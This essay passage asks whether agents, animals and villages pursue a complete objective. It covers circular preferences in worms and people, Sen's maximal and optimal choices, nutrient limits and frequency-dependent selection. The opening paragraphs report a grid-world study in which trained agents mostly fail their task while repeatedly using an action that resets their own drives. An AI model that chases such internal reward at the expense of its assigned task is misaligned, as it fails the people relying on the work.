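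Capping the reward from a signal does not always stop an agent from pursuing it at the expense of its task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with agents that learned by trial and error to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simple grid world. Reaching the goal earned up to 1. The agents also had three growing needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors, and earned a reward for reducing their total drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. They started each game with a drive of 0.75, so reducing it could never earn them more than 0.75 in total. Some agents also had an action that reset every need to zero. Agents without the reset learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, and agents with it learned the task in 2 of 80. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and none of 20. Metoyer later checked 200 layouts of each task and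 found that solving was worth more than 0.75 on every one, so it was the better policy by the agents' own objective. The best routes he found used the reset once or twice on the way to the goal and earned at least 1.46, while the trained agents in the first task earned about 0.7.

The cap removed any incentive to abandon the task, but it didn't ensure that the agents would learn to complete it. Their actions stayed close to random. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that random use of the reset kept their needs so low that frequent small rewards obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored task completion in all 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3. These results cover one learning method on two simple tasks. They are weak evidence about regulators because the method trained the agents to maximize total reward and gave them no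 mechanism for holding a need at a set level. The agents still used the reset more when their needs grew faster, on about 19 to 27 per cent of steps compared with 6 to 10 per cent, so someone who saw only that behaviour could easily mistake them for regulators.

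## When there is no complete objective to maximize

Programmers write down objectives for artificial agents, but nobody has written one down for an animal or a village. A critic of Bateson therefore has to assume that the possible states of an animal or village already form a ranking from worst to best. That ranking may not exist, because a creature might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or might have no preference at all between some options. Even if the ranking exists, it may be impossible to express in numbers. And if the critic offers fitness as the completed objective, natural selection may not maximize it.

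### Preferences that run in a circle

Bateson doubted in passing that mammals' preferences are always transitive. He may have been influenced partly by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who chaired the Macy conferences. McCulloch's *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945) describes a net of six neurons that would give an animal circular preferences.

He began with closed circuits. When an animal acts for a purpose, signals go out to its muscles, its movements change its situation, and new signals come back through its senses. For the animal to choose one act over another, the circuit for the first has to inhibit the circuit for the second. If act A's circuit inhibits those of acts B and C, and B's inhibits C's, the animal has a hierarchy of values, and one can draw the net on a flat sheet without crossing any lines. But A's circuit might inhibit B's,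 B's inhibit C's, and C's inhibit A's. That net needs one crossing on a flat sheet, and the simplest surface on which it needs none is that of a doughnut.

An animal with the second net would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. McCulloch concluded that its values have no common scale, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. He called this arrangement a *heterarchy* and denied that it was a fault, describing it as "consistency of an order too high to permit construction of a scale of values".

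The conclusion depends on the circle of inhibition, not on the doughnut, and it is about what a nervous system could do. McCulloch wrote that experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had found real circles, and that one would be enough to refute the idea of a common scale, but he cited none of the experiments. He also did not explain what his animal would do if A, B and C were all available at once, when every circuit would be inhibiting another.

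A critic of Bateson can reply that such an animal would not last. If it will give up a seed to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, it ends up with C again and three fewer seeds. There is good reason to expect selection to remove circular preferences that regularly harm animals, but others may persist because an animal may seldom meet the same three options in that order.

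### Worms, bees and gamblers

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish, with two attractive chemicals at the edges, and counted how many went to each. They tested 28 options, mostly different doses of seven chemicals, in all 378 possible pairs. The worms typically preferred the option that was more attractive when offered alone.

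But worms' preferences among three chemicals at particular doses formed a circle. They preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. This is at least partly because diacetyl changes how worms respond to trimethylthiazole. With a moderate amount of diacetyl in the background, they moved away from trimethylthiazole instead of towards it. A background of trimethylthiazole did not affect their attraction to diacetyl. Iwanir and colleagues traced this one-way effect to particular sensory neurons, so it somewhat resembles the one-way inhibition in McCulloch's net.

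The data were good enough to classify 243 sets of three different chemicals, and only 3 per cent of these were fully circular. Iwanir and colleagues warn that such figures depend greatly on which chemicals the experimenter includes.

A critic of Bateson could say that trimethylthiazole near diacetyl is a different option from trimethylthiazole near isoamyl alcohol. The circle of preferences alone would not justify that reply, but the background experiments support it independently. The reply still weakens the objective, because each chemical's score now depends on which other chemical is nearby, so nobody could score the three separately and then predict which of any two the worms would choose.

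Many animals rank their options consistently. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies' preferences among several inbred lines of females formed a single order, and that these preferences helped the males produce more offspring. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists other studies that found transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds. But *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes an experiment in which honeybees had intransitive preferences among artificial flowers that differed in height and sugar concentration.

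Circles can also appear by chance when little is at stake. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey whose food choices formed several circles when she was sated. She seems to have faced each pair only twice in that condition, and a sated animal may hardly care which food it gets.

The best-known evidence about people comes from gambles that the psychologist Amos Tversky devised in 1969. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, the next an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on up to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The chances of winning look almost the same between neighbouring gambles, so a person may choose the bigger prize. The difference in chances is obvious between the first gamble and the last, so the same person may choose the better chance. Their choices then form a circle. Some of Tversky's participants seemed to choose this way.

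People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, so researchers have to define preference by frequency. The usual rule, *weak stochastic transitivity*, requires that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least half the time. *Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) points out that people can break this rule without ever having an intransitive preference.

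Suppose someone's ranking changes with their mood, and is equally often A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is transitive, yet this person will choose A over B two times in three, and likewise B over C and C over A.

A stricter test can separate changing moods from real circles. Any single ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences in a circle, so if someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the frequencies of the three preferences can add up to no more than 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. If each were 90 per cent, they would add up to 2.7, which no mixture could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the data from many experiments designed to elicit intransitive choices were consistent with transitive preferences.

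In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of Tversky's task and report that many people predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. This does not rule out transitive preferences, because a person whose ranking changes but stays transitive can also violate that rule. The worms raise a similar problem, since worms with different transitive rankings could produce circular preferences when their choices are added together. Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole rather than diacetyl. Most of them preferred diacetyl the second time, which is evidence against fixed differences between worms.

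### How a maximizer can choose in a circle

Even an animal whose preferences form a stable circle may still have an objective. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that a strategy that maximizes fitness can produce intransitive choices, because an option the animal doesn't take now may protect it against bad luck later. Suppose C is a dependable emergency food, B is a gamble, and A is a mediocre food that cannot save a starving animal. The animal chooses B over C because it can fall back on C if the gamble fails. It chooses C over A. But if only A and B are available, the gamble is too dangerous, so it chooses A.

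McNamara, Trimmer and Houston found in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that maximizing the rate of food gain can have the same effect when options may disappear or reappear. A University of Bristol account of their work, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, explains this with fruits that take different times to handle. In the following made-up case, another animal will take the fruits if they are left too long.

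| Fruit | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before another animal takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 1 |

If A and B are available, an animal that eats A first can still eat B, for a total of 20 units of energy, but if it eats B first, A will be gone. If B and C are available, it can get only one of them, so it should take B, which has more energy. If A and C are available, it should eat C first and then A, for a total of 18. An observer who recorded only its first bites would conclude that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

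This animal has a sound objective, total energy, and it ranks its possible plans consistently. "A then B" beats "C then A", which beats "B alone". But it has no ranking of the fruits themselves. A critic can therefore explain some circular preferences by describing the options more fully, provided someone can measure the added details, such as how long a fruit takes to eat.

Experimenters can also create apparent circles by changing an animal's condition. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, note that animals, unlike people, can't be told about their options and have to learn about them from experience. Animals that learned about richer options may be better fed when tested, and a well-fed animal can have good reason to choose differently from a hungry one. Neither explanation accounts for the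 worms' circle, which apparently comes from how their senses work, but both make it risky to infer from a circle that no objective exists.

### Options that nobody has ranked

A chooser may also be unable to say which of two options is better. Suppose a village has saved enough for a grand temple festival, a smaller version of it, or repairs to a dam. Everyone agrees the grand festival is better than the smaller one, but they cannot say whether the repairs are better than either festival, worse, or exactly as good.

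The economist Amartya Sen's 1997 paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice* distinguishes a *maximal* option, which no available option beats, from an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other available option. The grand festival and the repairs are both maximal here, because nothing beats them. No option is optimal, because the villagers judge neither the festival nor the repairs to be at least as good as the other.

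Sen and Bateson use "maximum" and "optimum" in conflicting ways. For Bateson, a maximum is the greatest amount of some good, and aiming for it is a mistake that aiming for an optimum corrects. Sen applies the terms to options, and optimality is his stricter standard, since every optimal option is maximal but a maximal option may not be optimal. When Sen defended maximizing without optimizing, he meant choosing an option that no other option beats. A village can choose this way without trying to get as much as possible of anything.

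Sen's example was Buridan's ass, which in the old story starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better. If the ass could not compare them, neither was optimal, but both were maximal, and either would have been better than starving.

For any menu, the maximal options become optimal if we change the relation between options so that two count as equally good whenever neither is better than the other. Every pair is then ranked, since no option can be both better and worse than another. An option is now at least as good as every other exactly when no other is better than it, which is the definition of "maximal". Sen used this result to show that maximal choices can look just like optimal ones.

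The result supports a critic of Bateson less than it seems to, because the new relation may not be transitive. The grand festival would tie with the repairs, and the repairs with the smaller festival, but the grand festival would still be better than the smaller one. No numbers can fit this pattern, since the two ties would require all three options to have the same number, so the village would have a completed relation but no objective function.

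A critic could instead get numbers by scoring the grand festival 3, the repairs 2 and the smaller festival 1. These scores fit the only comparison the villagers made, and someone who followed them would always choose a maximal option. Such scores exist for any finite set of options whose comparisons don't form a circle. But the villagers' judgments fit equally well with 2 for the grand festival and 3 for the repairs. Those judgments allow either choice when both are possible, whereas someone following the first scores would have to hold the grand festival and someone following the second would have to repair the dam.

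Treating incomparable options as tied also hides a difference in behaviour. If the villagers thought the grand festival and the repairs exactly equal, making the repairs slightly cheaper would decide the matter. If they cannot compare the two, a small saving may leave them just as undecided.

The critic might reply that the village has to choose something, and that its choices will reveal a ranking. Suppose it plans the grand festival, then switches to the repairs, and later drops the repairs for the smaller festival. It never switches to an option it judges worse than its current plan, but it ends up with something worse than its first plan. The village can avoid this by remembering that it gave up the grand festival and refusing to switch to the smaller one. It will then act as though it had ranked the repairs above both festivals. But the villagers had no such ranking when they gave up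 the grand festival, so the ranking cannot explain that choice.

### Calcium, vitamins and the scarcest good

Bateson's remark that calcium will not replace vitamins could mean that one need has strict priority over another. Suppose an animal prefers the diet with more calcium, however slight the difference, and considers vitamins only when two diets contain the same amount of calcium. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no objective function can represent it if calcium can vary continuously.

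To see why, suppose there were such a function, U. For any amount of calcium x, a diet with one unit of vitamins is better than a diet with none, so there is a gap between U(x, 0) and the higher value U(x, 1). The gaps for different amounts of calcium cannot overlap, because every diet with more calcium ranks above every diet with less. Each gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so every possible amount of calcium would need its own fraction. But Georg Cantor proved that the points on a line, unlike the fractions, cannot all be put in a list. There are therefore too few fractions, so U does not exist.

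The critic has a good reply, which is that no animal can detect infinitely small differences. If calcium comes in whole milligrams, c, the animal's ranking of diets has a simple score:

c + v/(1 + v)

where v is the amount of vitamins. The second term is always less than 1, so no amount of vitamins can make up for one milligram of calcium. A diet with 500 milligrams and 9 units of vitamins scores 500.9, while one with 501 milligrams and no vitamins scores 501.

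Strict priority is also a poor account of what Bateson meant, since an animal that gave up all its vitamins for a trace more calcium would soon be ill. A better account is that health depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to need. In the nineteenth century, the chemist Justus von Liebig popularized a similar idea about crops, known as the *law of the minimum*, which is easy to write as a single number. If an animal needs 1,000 milligrams of calcium and 15 micrograms of vitamin D a day, its health could be the smaller of

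c/1,000 and d/15

where d is its intake of vitamin D. With 2,000 milligrams of calcium and 7.5 micrograms of vitamin D, it scores 0.5. Doubling the calcium leaves the score at 0.5, but doubling the vitamin D raises it to 1.

Toxicity can be added to the same minimum as a third term, (4,000 − c)/2,000, which falls as calcium rises. Health is then the smallest of the three terms. If vitamin D is plentiful, health is highest at about 1,333 milligrams of calcium, where deficiency and excess limit it equally. This objective function has an optimum of the kind Bateson described, and more of one nutrient still never makes up for a lack of another.

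Goods that cannot replace each other can therefore still be compared by their effects. For the ground beetles, protein did not replace fat, but the possible diets could still be ranked by the number of eggs.

Programmers face a version of this problem when they try to express a task as a numerical reward for each step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on an agent's current situation and action. Suppose an agent may go round a ring of rooms in either direction, as long as it never turns back. If going clockwise throughout and going anticlockwise throughout both earn the highest possible total, then both moves are best in every room, so an agent that keeps turning back earns just as much. A reward that also depends on the agent's previous move can solve this case. *Settling the Reward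 Hypothesis* (Michael Bowling and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences behind the goal are complete and transitive, meet two other standard conditions for choices under risk, and meet a fifth condition about delay. No reward of this kind can therefore fully express circular or incomplete preferences.

### Selection without a maximand

The success of a trait often depends on what other members of the population do. This is a difficulty for Bateson's critic, who seemed to have found in fitness a complete objective that did not depend on what any animal prefers. Suppose that a species has three types, called rock, paper and scissors after the moves in the game, and that individuals meet in random pairs. The table gives the average number of offspring each row's type has when it meets each column's type.

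| | Meets rock | Meets paper | Meets scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Paper | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If rock makes up 60 per cent of the population and paper and scissors 20 per cent each, rock averages 2.0 offspring, paper 2.4 and scissors 1.6, so paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors does best, and once scissors is common, rock does. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a cycle like this in 1996 among side-blotched lizards, whose males have three throat colours, each with its own way of getting mates.

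Selection never raises the average number of offspring in this population. The average is always 2, whatever the mix, because each winner's extra offspring match the loser's shortfall. In the standard model with continuous change, selection also cannot keep raising any other quantity that depends only on the mix. The population goes round a closed loop in that model, and when it returns to its starting mix, the quantity must return to its starting value.

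Full cycles may be unusual, but biologists have found frequency-dependent selection even under simple laboratory conditions, where they least expected it. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) tested beneficial mutations in the bacterium *E. coli* by starting competitions with one strain at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 per cent of the population. In roughly 80 per cent of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and usually shrank as the strain spread. One reason is that a fast-growing strain uses up the shared glucose sooner when it is in the majority, which leaves it less time to outgrow its rival.

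Ascensao and colleagues also report "non-transitive" fitness, by which they mean that one cannot calculate a strain's advantage over another by comparing each with a third, not that they found circles. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* is closer to the game. It describes an experiment on yeast that carried a "killer" virus, in which selection left the evolved populations less fit than their own ancestors. Selection acted on the viruses inside each cell as well as on the cells, so the result may not apply to simpler cases.

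The philosopher Jonathan Birch has examined what biologists could mean when they write that selection maximizes fitness. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims:

| | Where evolution comes to rest | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | Only at a maximum of mean fitness | Towards higher mean fitness |
| Fitness of each individual | Only where every organism has the best feasible phenotype for itself | Towards that state |

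A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour. Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that none of these claims implies any of the others. For instance, selection could always increase a population's fitness, yet the population could stop changing before its fitness reached the maximum.

One of his examples is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which protects people from malaria if they inherit one copy and makes them seriously ill if they inherit two. Suppose that fitness is 0.8 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0 with two. If people mate at random, mean fitness is highest, at about 0.83, when one gene in six is the sickle form, and selection will bring the population to that point. Even at this maximum, only about 28 per cent of people have the best genotype, and about 3 per cent have the worst, because parents with one copy each will have some children with none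 and some with two.

Claims that selection raises mean fitness hold in simple models with one gene, random mating and fitness that does not depend on frequency, but they can fail with more than one gene. In a model that Patrick Moran published in 1964, two genes were enough for selection to reduce mean fitness and leave the population far from any peak. This can happen because a gene that helps a parent may harm offspring who inherit it in a different combination. Birch reports that under frequency-dependent selection, a population can even settle where mean fitness is at a minimum.

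Defenders of the claim about mean fitness have often cited a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, but Birch explains that it covers only part of the change in mean fitness. The theorem equates the rate of increase due to changes in gene frequency with a variance, which cannot be negative, so it seems to prove that selection never lowers the mean. But this is the rate at which mean fitness would rise if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same, and selection usually alters those effects as it alters the frequencies. In the rock, paper and scissors population, more paper would raise the mean if paper went on averaging 2.4 offspring. But as paper spreads, it meets less rock and its average falls, so the mean stays at 2.

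A better reply drops the claim about mean fitness and keeps the one about individuals. Suppose a short tree among short trees leaves 10 seedlings, and a tall tree among short ones leaves 12 because it gets more light. Among tall trees, a short tree leaves 4 and a tall one leaves 7. Tall trees will take over, and the mean will fall from 10 to 7. Yet every tree in the tall forest has the best height for itself, given the others. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. As Birch notes, this is a meaningful kind of maximization, even though the population may be far from any maximum of mean fitness.

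The sickle-cell example is also a problem for this claim, because most people in it do not have the best genotype. In reply, the biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before it reaches a final stop at a Nash equilibrium. The sickle-cell population might be at a temporary stop, since a new mutation could one day protect people from malaria without making anyone ill. But this reply is about the long run, and a species that biologists study today may still be at one of the earlier stops. A population that cycles like the game may have no final stop. The game has a Nash equilibrium, at equal thirds, but in the standard model selection keeps the population cycling around it forever.

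Birch concludes that it may be a mistake to look for a maximization principle that theory alone can prove for all populations. He suggests looking for principles that hold under certain conditions, then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. He also argues that biologists don't need a universal principle to generate hypotheses with optimality models.

On this view, a critic of Bateson has to argue case by case. The best level of calcium in an animal's blood probably depends little on the levels in its neighbours' blood, so fitness may work well there as a completed objective. It works less well for body size, or for what Bateson called combat, where the best amount depends on how much other animals have. Even Parker's prediction for dung flies may partly depend on what other males do, because the time a male needs to find and guard a female could change if all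 the others mated for longer. The 41 minutes he predicted would then be the best mating time given how the flies he watched behaved, and a different population could have a different optimum.
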